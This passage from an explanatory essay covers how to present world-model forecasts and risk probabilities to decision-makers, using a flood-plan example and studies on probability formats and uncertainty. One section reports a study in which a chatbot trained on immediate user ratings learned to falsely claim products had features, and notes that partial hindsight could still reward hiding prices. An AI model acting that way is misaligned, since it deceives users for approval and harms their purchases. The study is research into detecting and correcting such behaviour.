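| No help in choosing | 20% | 40% |
| Narrate, then choose | 73% | 70% |
| Choose without narrating | 57% | 33% |
| Label as success or failure | 73% | 10% |

Each task had only 20 trials per method, so small differences mean little, but the drop in success with labels is far too large to be chance. The cup task shows why it happened. The original instruction was to serve a cup of water to a guest, so the robot should hold the cup by the handle and keep its gripper out of the water. Under the new instruction, the handle was covered in oil, so the robot should hold the rim. The classifier had learned to label a grip on the handle as a success, and the method that used it never succeeded with the new instruction. A narration that mentions the handle is still accurate when the handle is oily, and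 the judge can draw a different conclusion from it.

A label has somebody's values built in. If the city trains a labeler on the verdicts of a previous council that cared only about the average number of deaths, the labeler might mark Plan A "acceptable". A new council that dreads a flood with 500 deaths could reassess the plan from an account of what happens when the wall fails, but not from the label alone.

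Narration only postpones the problem, though. The researchers had their narrations describe where the gripper touches the object because they knew this would matter. If the new instruction had been to work quietly, a narration about handles and rims would have been little use.

FOREWARN also passes only the most likely future to the narrator, although its world model can predict many for the same movement. This may be a reasonable shortcut for a robot picking up a cup. For the flood plans, the narrator would describe no deaths under Plan A and five under Plan B. Both descriptions are true of the most likely future, but they leave out the 20 rollouts in which the wall fails, which the city needs to know about. Choosing rollouts at random would only partly fix this, because ten random rollouts of Plan A have an 18% chance of including a failure, and the city would need about 150 to have a 95%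 chance. It would be more efficient to pick out a failure on purpose and state that it has a 2% probability.

### Showing people the outcome before they rate

In the systems above, the judge always learned something about the outcome. Liang and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. Their method, hindsight simulation, is for chatbots that learn from people's ratings. People usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends. In hindsight simulation, a world model simulates what the user would do after the conversation and how it would turn out, and the evaluator sees this before rating the conversation. The world model's prompt leaves out the chatbot's words, just as the flood model should leave out a builder's sales pitch.

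The main experiments took place in a simulated shop. A customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The score, called "true utility", is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that doesn't meet the requirement. If they buy a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

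A language model played the customer and the evaluator during training. With immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama 2 earned mostly top marks, but its customers' average utility fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the evaluator saw simulated outcomes before rating, utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model also served as the world model, which made the simulated outcomes less accurate.

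The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama 3. Participants rated the conversation, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the conversation again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
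| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same right after the chat, but more than a point apart once they learned one fact about the outcome. Liang and colleagues published these results in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, but the chatbots use models that are several generations old. A current chatbot might behave differently in the shop, but people would presumably have just as much trouble judging advice before they knew how it turned out. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to a value judgment because people said how satisfied they were, although the researchers had told them what to want.

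How much of the outcome the evaluator sees also matters. Liang and colleagues distinguish partial hindsight, which reveals limited information, from oracle hindsight, which reveals everything. In an example from their appendix, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight tells the customer that only Option A is suitable, and the customer buys it. The purchase scores 0.81 by the researchers' formula (770 divided by 950), but an evaluator who sees only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues note that partial hindsight might therefore still encourage a chatbot to hide prices or lie about them, because the evaluator never learns about the products the customer didn't buy. This is one more reason to show the council both flood plans together, not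 only the one its advisers recommend.

### Films of things that would not happen

Robot world models can also turn their predictions into video for a person or a model to judge. The judge may describe the video perfectly and still be wrong about whether the plan would work, because a generated gripper can hold a bag of chips that a real one would drop. A rendering preserves the outcome if it shows success exactly when the real attempt would succeed.

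Wu and colleagues' results roughly separate errors in the generated video from errors in interpreting it. GPT-4o narrated only 52% of attempts correctly when it saw images of what really happened, and its accuracy fell 17 points, to 35%, when it saw generated images. The trained Llama model lost only 3 points, from 85% to 82%, when it was given latent states of predicted futures instead of real ones. Both sets of predictions came from the same world model, so part of the 17-point loss may have arisen when that model turned its latent states into pixels. Newer vision-language models will probably interpret video better, but that won't help if the video shows the wrong ending. When FOREWARN as a whole failed, it was mainly because the world model had predicted the future imprecisely.

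Text can show false successes too. Chae and colleagues examined 50 wrong predictions from their web model and found that 42% contained things that shouldn't have been there, such as products that the shop doesn't sell. Another 24% were correct but too vague to be useful. Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic results for whatever the agent proposes. Their largest model's plain-language descriptions of changes scored only 38.5 out of 100 for factual accuracy, as graded by GPT-4o. Yet when GPT-4o had to choose whether the generated or the real description was more realistic, the generated descriptions scored 54 out of 100, slightly better than even. A judge may therefore fail to notice false descriptions and be unable to correct for them.

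False successes are especially harmful when a program searches through many plans. Suppose that 10 plans out of 1,000 would work, and that the world model generates a video showing success for all 10 and for 2% of the rest. The judge will approve about 30 plans, and about 20 of them will fail. A false failure only loses a good plan, so anyone who tests a world model should count the two kinds of error separately. A robotics lab can do this by carrying out a sample of plans, filming them, and comparing each real ending with the generated one.

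Since a city can't build a sea wall and wait 20 years to see whether the film was right, it can test the model on past storms in other cities. It gives the model the conditions before each storm, renders the predictions, and checks whether walls fail in the renderings where they failed in reality. The test is fair only if the model has not learned from the records of those storms.

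## Stating probabilities and differences between plans

Tables, narratives and films all contain numbers, and the same number can be written accurately in several ways. Here are the average results for the flood plans, written in six ways.

| Over 20 years | Do nothing | Plan A (sea wall) | Plan B (raised buildings and evacuation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per million residents | 20 | 10 | 11 |
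| Average resident's chance of dying | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90,909 |
| Cut in expected deaths | – | 50% | 45% |
| Deaths prevented per million residents | – | 10 | 9 |
| Residents protected for each death prevented | – | 100,000 | 111,111 |
| Residents per million who survive | 999,980 | 999,990 | 999,989 |

A council that reads "50% against 45%" will probably think the wall has a comfortable lead. The same lead amounts to one death per million residents. In the last row the two plans look identical, and doing nothing looks almost as good as either. (All six rows use averages, so none of them reveals that the wall could fail and kill 500 people.)

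### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

Most research on such choices comes from medicine, where patients weigh the chances of benefit and harm. The largest survey of it is Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of experiments published through 2020 that gave patients or other lay people the same health numbers in at least two formats. It includes 316 articles about probabilities.

The team counts findings instead of studies. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of a study that compares percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small figures with some colored in). If the study measures what people remember, whether they can spot the best treatment and which treatment they choose, it produces nine findings, one for each pair of formats on each outcome. The 316 articles in the review produced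 1,119 findings.

Two experts scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10. The team then grouped similar findings and graded the evidence as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient. "Strong" means that credible findings agree, regardless of the size of the effect. Two findings can be enough, even if they come from the same article. Consistent evidence that a format makes no difference also counts as strong.

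Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) treated understanding, perception and choice separately, and the amount of evidence on each is uneven. For single probabilities, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* covers 218 findings on whether people can read, remember, compare and calculate with the numbers. The companion article, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, has 282 findings on how likely or worrying an event seems, but only 67 on what people did or intended to do, and most of those 67 rely on self-reports. There is more evidence about choice when people compare two probabilities, but it too is mostly about intentions.

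In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (2025), Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker compared the review with 35 recommendations published in 2021 by the International Patient Decision Aids Standards, an expert collaboration. They found strong support for using graphics that show both affected and unaffected people, keeping the same denominator throughout, and avoiding vague words, "1 in X" and relative risks. Support was weaker for adding context or labels such as "high risk", and both groups want more research on uncertainty and interactive formats. Nothing in the review contradicted the recommendations, but the two aren't fully independent because Zikmund-Fisher helped write both.

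### Words, percentages and "1 in X"

Words are the least reliable way to state a probability. The European Commission has official terms for how often drugs cause side effects, and "common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. In 12 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people who read these terms thought the side effects were more likely, more worrying or both than people who read the matching numbers did. On the Commission's scale, a 2% chance that the wall fails is "common". An engineer would probably call the same chance "unlikely", which would give the council a very different impression.

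The format of a numerical probability can affect how a judge reads it. The same chance that the wall fails can be written as "1 in 50" or "20 in 1,000". In 16 of 22 findings, an event seemed likelier or more worrying in the "1 in X" form than in another form, and the other 6 showed no difference. In *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, Sirota and colleagues (2014) ran five replications, and three of them found no significant effect. When they pooled their results with earlier ones, for a total of 1,131 people, "1 in X" raised ratings by 0.42 standard deviations. Two of three findings on intentions also showed an effect. A bigger X also means a smaller chance, so a hurried reader could easily take "1 in 100,000" to be a higher risk than "1 in 90,909".

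The choice between "2%" and "2 in 100" seems to matter less. None of the five clean comparisons in the review found a significant difference in how likely the event seemed. But in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, an experiment with five levels of risk, people who saw only a frequency rated the risk higher at every level than people who saw only the equivalent percentage. The difference mostly disappeared when people also saw the risks for different ages, and there was no overall difference when they saw a description of a person. A council that sees both plans beside the do-nothing figure has some context of this kind, so either form is probably fine.

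Percentages below 1% are awkward. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, is one of the two articles containing the 2021 recommendations. It cites evidence that people find 0.1% harder to understand than 1 in 1,000, and that small denominators such as 100 are easier than large ones such as 10,000. An average resident's risk under Plan A is hard to read as either 0.001% or 10 in 1,000,000, and "10 deaths in a city of a million" is easier.

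Whatever form a probability takes, the reader has to know what it is a fraction of. Bonner and colleagues describe a patient who hears that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of sexual problems. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients have such problems, but the patient may think that 30% of her own sexual encounters will go badly. Readers can misunderstand "The wall has a 2% chance of failing" in a similar way. The forecast means 2% over 20 years, but a reader who takes it to mean 2% every year would conclude that the wall has a 33% chance of failing in that time. "In 20 of 1,000 possible futures, the wall fails within the next 20 years" is longer but much harder to misread.

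Comparisons are easier when every number has the same denominator. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997), people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice the first. They seem to have reacted to the number of deaths and paid too little attention to the total it was out of. Later experiments on denominators and perceived risk gave mixed results, and Ancker and colleagues grade that evidence as insufficient. There is better evidence that people make fewer mistakes in calculations when the denominators match.

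### Natural frequencies and odds

Sometimes a judge has to combine several probabilities. Suppose the city could fit the wall with a sensor that detects weakness. The sensor raises an alarm before 90% of failures, but it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the futures in which the wall holds. If the alarm sounds, how likely is the wall to fail? Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 27\%.$$

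When the alarm sounds, the probability that the wall fails is about 27%, though many people would guess something near 90%. The calculation is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group. The wall fails in 20 of 1,000 futures, and the alarm sounds in 18 of those 20. It also sounds in 49 of the other 980. So the alarm sounds in 67 futures, and the wall fails in 18 of them.

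Natural frequencies help, but *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants still got the answer wrong with them. In the 2025 study, 167 medical students and 162 psychology students solved the same problem in natural frequencies and in odds, in random order. In the natural-frequency version, 10 of 1,000 people had a virus, and a test came back positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the other 990. In the odds version, the odds of infection were 10 to 990, and a positive test made them eight times higher. After one positive test the odds are therefore 80 to 990, and a second only requires multiplying by eight again, which gives 640 to 990. With natural frequencies, the student has to turn the counts back into rates and apply them again.

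| Correct answers | Natural frequencies | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Students did better with natural frequencies when a problem involved one test and with odds when it involved two, but about nine in ten failed the two-test problem even with odds. The advantage of odds didn't appear among students who had seen similar problems before. Students found the odds format harder to understand, but they rated the test as more accurate when it was described in odds.

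The city can mostly avoid this kind of problem, because a set of rollouts is already a set of natural frequencies. If the model simulates two sensors, a program can pick out the futures in which both raise an alarm and count the failures among them. The count would also reflect any tendency of the sensors to make the same mistakes, which simple multiplication ignores. With only 20 failures in 1,000 rollouts, the answer would be rough, but the city can run more. Bonner and colleagues similarly advise people who write for patients to do the math for the reader.

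### Relative and absolute differences

A forecast can state the difference between plans in relative terms ("Plan A cuts flood deaths by 50%") or absolute terms ("Plan A prevents 10 deaths per million residents"). A relative difference doesn't show the starting number of deaths, so it is 50% both for a plan that cuts deaths from 2 to 1 and for one that cuts them from 20,000 to 10,000.

The choice between the two can greatly affect people's answers, even when they have medical training. Primary care doctors in one experiment imagined being a 55-year-old woman whose chance of dying of cardiovascular disease within ten years would fall from 2% to 1% if she took a drug. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* reports that 68% of 132 doctors said they would take the drug to reduce their risk by 50%, but only 18% of 136 doctors said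 they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The first question gave a relative change in the chance of death, while the second gave absolute chances of avoiding it, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

Other experiments change only whether the difference is relative or absolute. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, collected 17 findings on intentions. In 14 of them, people were more willing to act after reading a relative reduction than the absolute figures. Trevena, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Current challenges when using numbers in patient decision aids*, the other article with the 2021 recommendations, advise against giving relative risks alone and see no advantage in adding the starting risk. They prefer giving the rate with and without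 treatment, or the absolute change.

They also warn against mixing relative and absolute terms. A review of American guidelines on cancer screening and prevention found that many gave the benefits in relative terms and the harms in absolute terms, which makes the benefits look larger. A brochure for the sea wall could do the same by stating that the wall would "halve flood deaths" but that a failure "would kill 0.05% of residents", which is 500 people.

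The fifth row of the opening table uses a format doctors call the number needed to treat. In six of seven findings, it persuaded people less than most other formats did, and Trevena and colleagues add that people understand it poorly. Two absolute formats can also have different effects. People worried less about a drug's side effects when they read that 3 more people in 100 would have them, on top of 10, than when they read "13 in 100" and "10 in 100". The city should therefore write "10 deaths" and "11 deaths" for the two plans, not "10 deaths" and "1 more".

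Absolute numbers are also easier to work with. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from "X in 100" than from percentages or "1 in X".

### Showing the people who are unharmed

A picture can also hide the starting point. If a poster shows only the deaths, with 20 red figures for doing nothing and 10 for the wall, it looks as if the wall saves half the city. If the poster also shows everyone who survives, the red figures are hard to see. At one square millimeter per resident, the full picture would cover a square meter, with 10 red dots for Plan A and 11 for Plan B.

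Experiments confirm that pictures showing only the people affected make a risk look larger and make viewers more eager to reduce it. In all six findings that compared such pictures with plain numbers, people who saw the pictures were willing to pay more for a safer product. All six come from three articles by overlapping authors, so other groups should repeat the experiments. Trevena and colleagues cite a trial in which the effect of hiding the unaffected weakened as the probability rose, so it may be especially strong for rare events such as flood deaths. A bar chart whose axis doesn't start at zero can mislead in the same way.

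A full icon array makes a chance look smaller than the number alone does, but adding the array beside the number seems to leave perceptions unchanged and may make the number easier to understand. In *Too Worried to Judge*, a small experiment on medical decisions, people rated the difficulty of the information about breast cancer at 3.04 on average when they saw icons and 4.07 when they read frequencies. The strength of their recommendations hardly differed (7.35 and 7.34).

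For the flood plans, an array of futures would be more useful than an array of residents. In a grid of 1,000 squares, one per rollout, Plan A would have 20 dark squares, which would look rare but still be noticeable. Each square would need a label or color showing the number of deaths, because otherwise a future with 500 deaths would look no worse than one with 5.

### Deaths or survivors

The most famous experiment on wording is about public policy. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the country acted. One group of 152 chose between these programs:

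- 200 people will be saved.
- There is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

A second group of 155 chose between these:

- 400 people will die.
- There is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

The numbers are the same in both versions, but 72% chose the certain outcome in the version about saving people, and only 22% chose it in the version about deaths. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). The effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial but roughly half the original size.

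Whether people are irrational here depends on whether the two versions mean the same thing. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argued that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". If they also take "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400", the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, and it makes sense to switch. When Mandel added "exactly", the effect disappeared. However, Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, still found the effect after removing the ambiguity.

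Another argument is that a speaker's choice of words carries information. *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (McKenzie and Nelson, 2003) found that people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. A council member who hears an adviser talk about deaths might reasonably infer that the adviser thinks the plan is bad. This defense is weaker when a program always uses the same wording, because the council member then can't infer anything about the particular plan from it.

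If "10 deaths" and "999,990 survivors" lead to different verdicts, the city has a problem whether the cause is bad reasoning or a sensible guess about what the writer meant. Kühberger (1995), in *The Framing of Decisions*, found that this framing effect disappeared when the options stated both how many people would live and how many would die. An early list of decision-aid standards, quoted in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, likewise recommends showing both survival and death rates.

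It is hard to predict which plan a given wording would help. People like a single option more when they read that 90% of patients survive than when they read that 10% die. The pattern reverses for an improvement, where "cuts the chance of death from 10% to 5%" attracts more people than "raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%". A firm selling the wall could use both effects by advertising "a 98% chance of no deaths" and "half as many deaths".

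The disease problem doesn't settle the matter either. Plan A resembles the gamble and Plan B the safer choice, so describing outcomes as deaths might push the council toward Plan A, the wall. But the gamble had a two-thirds chance of going badly, while the wall has a 2% chance. According to Kahneman and Tversky's theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities, which might push the council toward Plan B.

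### Which formats to use

The table lists the formats the city should prefer, with the review's grades for the evidence that the choice of format makes a difference.

| Prefer | Avoid | Understanding | Perceived risk or benefit | Choice (mostly intentions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Words such as "rare" | Insufficient | Strong | Strong for single risks |
| "20 in 1,000" | "1 in 50" | Strong for calculating differences | Strong | Moderate |
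| One denominator throughout | Several denominators | Moderate to strong for calculation | Insufficient | Not tested |
| Absolute figures for each plan | Relative differences alone | Mostly weak or insufficient | Strong | Strong |
| Graphics that include the unaffected | Graphics that hide them | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Deaths and survivors together | Only one of them | Mixed | Moderate for harms, strong for benefits | Strong |

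The grades in the last row are for the effect of switching between the two wordings. There is much less evidence that giving both wordings removes this effect.

If the council's page followed this advice, it might read: "In a city of 1,000,000 people, we expect 20 flood deaths over 20 years if we do nothing, 10 with Plan A and 11 with Plan B. Under Plan A, nobody dies in 980 of 1,000 possible futures, and 500 people die in the other 20. Under Plan B, 5 people die in 600 futures and 20 die in the other 400." The page could add that at least 999,500 residents survive in all of these futures.

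Most of this evidence comes from people thinking about their own health, and the review left out studies of professionals. A council deciding for a million people can reasonably give the same number more weight than any one resident would. The wall lowers an average resident's risk of death by 0.001 percentage points, which the resident could sensibly ignore when deciding whether to move house. Across the city, that reduction means 10 fewer expected deaths. A format that stops a patient from overreacting to a tiny risk could therefore lead a council to underreact to the same risk across a city, which is a good reason to give the council the number of deaths as well as the rate.

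## Showing how uncertain the forecast is

A council that reads "in 20 of 1,000 possible futures, the wall fails" may well ask how sure the engineers are about the 20. So far the flood example has assumed that the world model is correct. Suppose the engineers have checked it against other models and the records of past storms. Their average estimate is still 2%, and they are 90% sure that the true chance of failure is between 0.5% and 6%.

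The 2% reflects outcome spread, or how much results differ from one future to the next. That spread would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can know which storms will come. The range from 0.5% to 6% reflects model doubt, or how far the model may be wrong. Researchers often call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. Better evidence can reduce model doubt, but more rollouts can't. A million rollouts would show precisely how often the wall fails in the model, but the model could still be wrong about the ground under the wall.

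Since a failure kills 500 people, Plan A's expected deaths are 500 times the chance of failure, or 2.5 to 30. If the other figures stay fixed, at 11 deaths for Plan B and 20 for doing nothing, Plan A could have the fewest expected deaths of the three options or the most.

| True chance that the wall fails | Plan A's expected deaths | Best option on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | A |
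| 2% | 10 | A |
| 2.2% | 11 | A and B tie |
| 4% | 20 | B (A ties with doing nothing) |
| 6% | 30 | B (A is worse than doing nothing) |

A judge who cares only about expected deaths could ignore the range, take the average estimate of 2%, and build the wall. But the range also bears on whether to learn more before building. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there is a 40% chance that the true figure is 0.5%, a 45% chance that it is 2%, and a 15% chance that it is 6%. The average is 2%, so building the wall at once means 10 expected deaths. If the city first pays for a survey that reveals the true figure, it can build the wall in the first two cases and switch to Plan B in the last:

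$$0.40 \times 2.5 + 0.45 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 11 = 7.15$$

The survey would prevent almost three deaths on average. A council that saw only "2%" would have no reason to order it.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Telling the council that the wall is "very unlikely" to fail would be simpler. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses terms like this in its reports and gives each an official meaning. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these terms. The researchers asked 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open a table of official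 meanings, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence.

| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Putting the numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The separate table helped only slightly. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The results for "very unlikely" were even worse, though some sentences contained a confusing double negative ("very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue"), which may have raised the estimates. A council member who took "very unlikely" to mean 33% would put the wall's expected deaths at 165.

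*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers beside the words helped. According to a news article, FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people overall read the terms as intended without the numbers and 40% did with them, so most people still misread them even with the numbers.

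Budescu also proposes redefining the terms to match everyday use. In a re-analysis of British and Australian answers, definitions based on what Americans said they meant by the terms fitted about 40% of interpretations, compared with 26% for the official definitions. Some of that gain is automatic, because a wider range includes more answers. A wider definition of "very unlikely" would also be less useful to a council that needs to tell 2% from 6%.

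Organizations don't agree on the terms either. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, calls a 2% chance "extremely unlikely", while the IPCC would call it "very unlikely". The engineers' range from 0.5% to 6% covers three EFSA terms, from "almost impossible" to "very unlikely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares organizations' probability scales and shows that even the upper limit of "likely" is 90% at NATO but 100% at the IPCC.

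EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) describes further problems with expressing probability in words. People often use "unlikely" for outcomes that never happen. In one experiment, this habit persisted when people read "unlikely (20% chance)" but not when they read "20% chance (unlikely)", so the number should come before the word.

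Language models can interpret probability words differently from people, which matters if a model writes or judges the rendering. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 of these expressions into percentages. The models ranked the expressions as people do but gave most of them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% in studies of people. If a model writes that the wall is "unlikely" to fail, a human reader may therefore think the risk is lower than the model estimated.

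Petridis and colleagues also had the models turn numbers into words and then back into numbers. The best model, GPT-5.5, was off by 4.5 points on average, enough to turn 2% into 6.5%. Four small models did worse than if they had answered "50" every time. Newer models may be more consistent, but it is still safer to have a program copy the numbers into the rendering.

### Whether a range lowers trust

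Officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the combined results of the four experiments, in standard deviations.

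| Compared with no mention of uncertainty | Numeric range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

A vague admission of doubt reduced trust much more than a range did. The researchers also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the 3.9% rate noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

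The pattern held in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a British follow-up, some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, and adding a range of 371 to 1,081 didn't significantly reduce their trust in it. This test is the most similar to the flood forecast, although it covered a week instead of 20 years.

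Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies found no effect. The kind of uncertainty may still matter. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among scientists slightly lowered it (by 0.12). The city might therefore lose a little trust if it presents its range as a disagreement between teams of engineers.

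The evidence is mixed on whether readers' existing opinions affect how they respond to uncertainty. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, attitudes to immigration didn't change how people responded to uncertainty about migration figures. But according to Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, the effect on trust depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. They expected uncertainty to reduce trust most when the evidence supports the reader's view, for example when supporters of the wall learn that a favorable forecast is uncertain.

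It is reasonable for readers to trust a number less when it is uncertain. The bigger worry is that they may ignore how wide the range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was didn't change significantly. A council might react to "0.5% to 6%" much as it would to "1.9% to 2.1%". Telling the council that the plans tie at 2.2% gives it a figure to compare the range with.

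Readers also have to guess which values within a range are most probable. In experiments that Hart and colleagues describe, some people assumed every value was equally likely, others favored the middle, and roughly one in ten thought the ends were most likely. If every value from 0.5% to 6% were equally likely, the average would be 3.25%, the wall's expected deaths would be about 16, and Plan B would be the better choice. In the experiments, fewer people thought that all values were equally likely or that the ends were most likely when the range came with a central estimate and a confidence level.

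### Error bars, dots and hurricane cones

A range is usually drawn as an error bar, a line that extends above and below an average. According to *MetaExplorer* (2023), many studies have found that people misread these intervals. For instance, when an error bar is drawn on a bar chart, people think values below the average, inside the colored bar, are more likely than values equally far above it.

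An error bar can also represent either kind of uncertainty. After a million rollouts of Plan A, a 95% confidence interval for average deaths would run from about 9.9 to 10.1. A council that saw this narrow bar might conclude that about 10 people will die, although no rollout has 10 deaths. The bar shows only how precisely the analysts know the model's average, not how widely outcomes vary or whether the model is right. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites an experiment that found 95% confidence intervals can mislead people more than intervals showing where 95% of outcomes fall.

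A fan chart shows intervals over time as shaded bands that usually widen toward the future. Like a 95% interval, a 95% band for Plan A would stay at zero for all 20 years and miss the wall's failure. People can also misread a range because of how it is labeled. Hart and colleagues describe a study in which people saw a picture of a range of forecast temperatures, with its probability explained in a separate key. Many focused on one end of the range, apparently because they mistook the range for the day's high and low. This mistake was much less common when a sentence gave the range and its probability together, and the pictures had no advantage over text.

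A quantile dotplot replaces the range with stacked dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5%, so a reader can find a probability by counting. Kay and colleagues developed these plots for predictions of when a bus will arrive, and people read probabilities from them more accurately than from smooth curves. Fernandes and colleagues later paid people for good decisions about when to leave for the bus. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) describes their study, which compared twelve displays. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites both studies as evidence that dotplots work, but participants in its own pilot didn't know what the dots meant and found the plots fuzzier than smooth curves until someone explained them.

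For the flood plans, a dotplot would work well for model doubt. Each dot would mark a possible value for the chance of failure, and a line at 2.2% would let the council count the dots on each side. A dotplot would work badly for deaths, because 20 dots can't show a 2% chance, so all of Plan A's dots would be at zero. The grid of 1,000 futures is better for that.

Hypothetical outcome plots, which Hullman and colleagues introduced, animate a series of sampled outcomes. They tend to reduce errors when untrained people estimate effect sizes. But a short animation of Plan A, like any small random sample of its rollouts, would probably not show the wall failing. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), Kale and colleagues compared these animations with intervals, smooth curves and dotplots, and found that the designs that gave the best estimates didn't lead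 to the best decisions. So a chart that helps the council read the forecast correctly may not help it choose.

People can also misread uncertainty shown on a map. American hurricane forecasts show a cone that widens along the storm's expected path and marks where the storm's center will probably go. People may think that places outside the cone are safe, but the center sometimes leaves the cone, and wind and floods reach well beyond the center. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, found that viewers can also mistake the widening cone for a growing storm. People who saw a bundle of possible tracks instead had a better sense of the probabilities, but they could give too much weight to a single track that crossed the place they were judging. A flood map that outlines the area at risk could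 similarly reassure people who live one street outside the line.

### Applying EFSA's guidance to the flood plans

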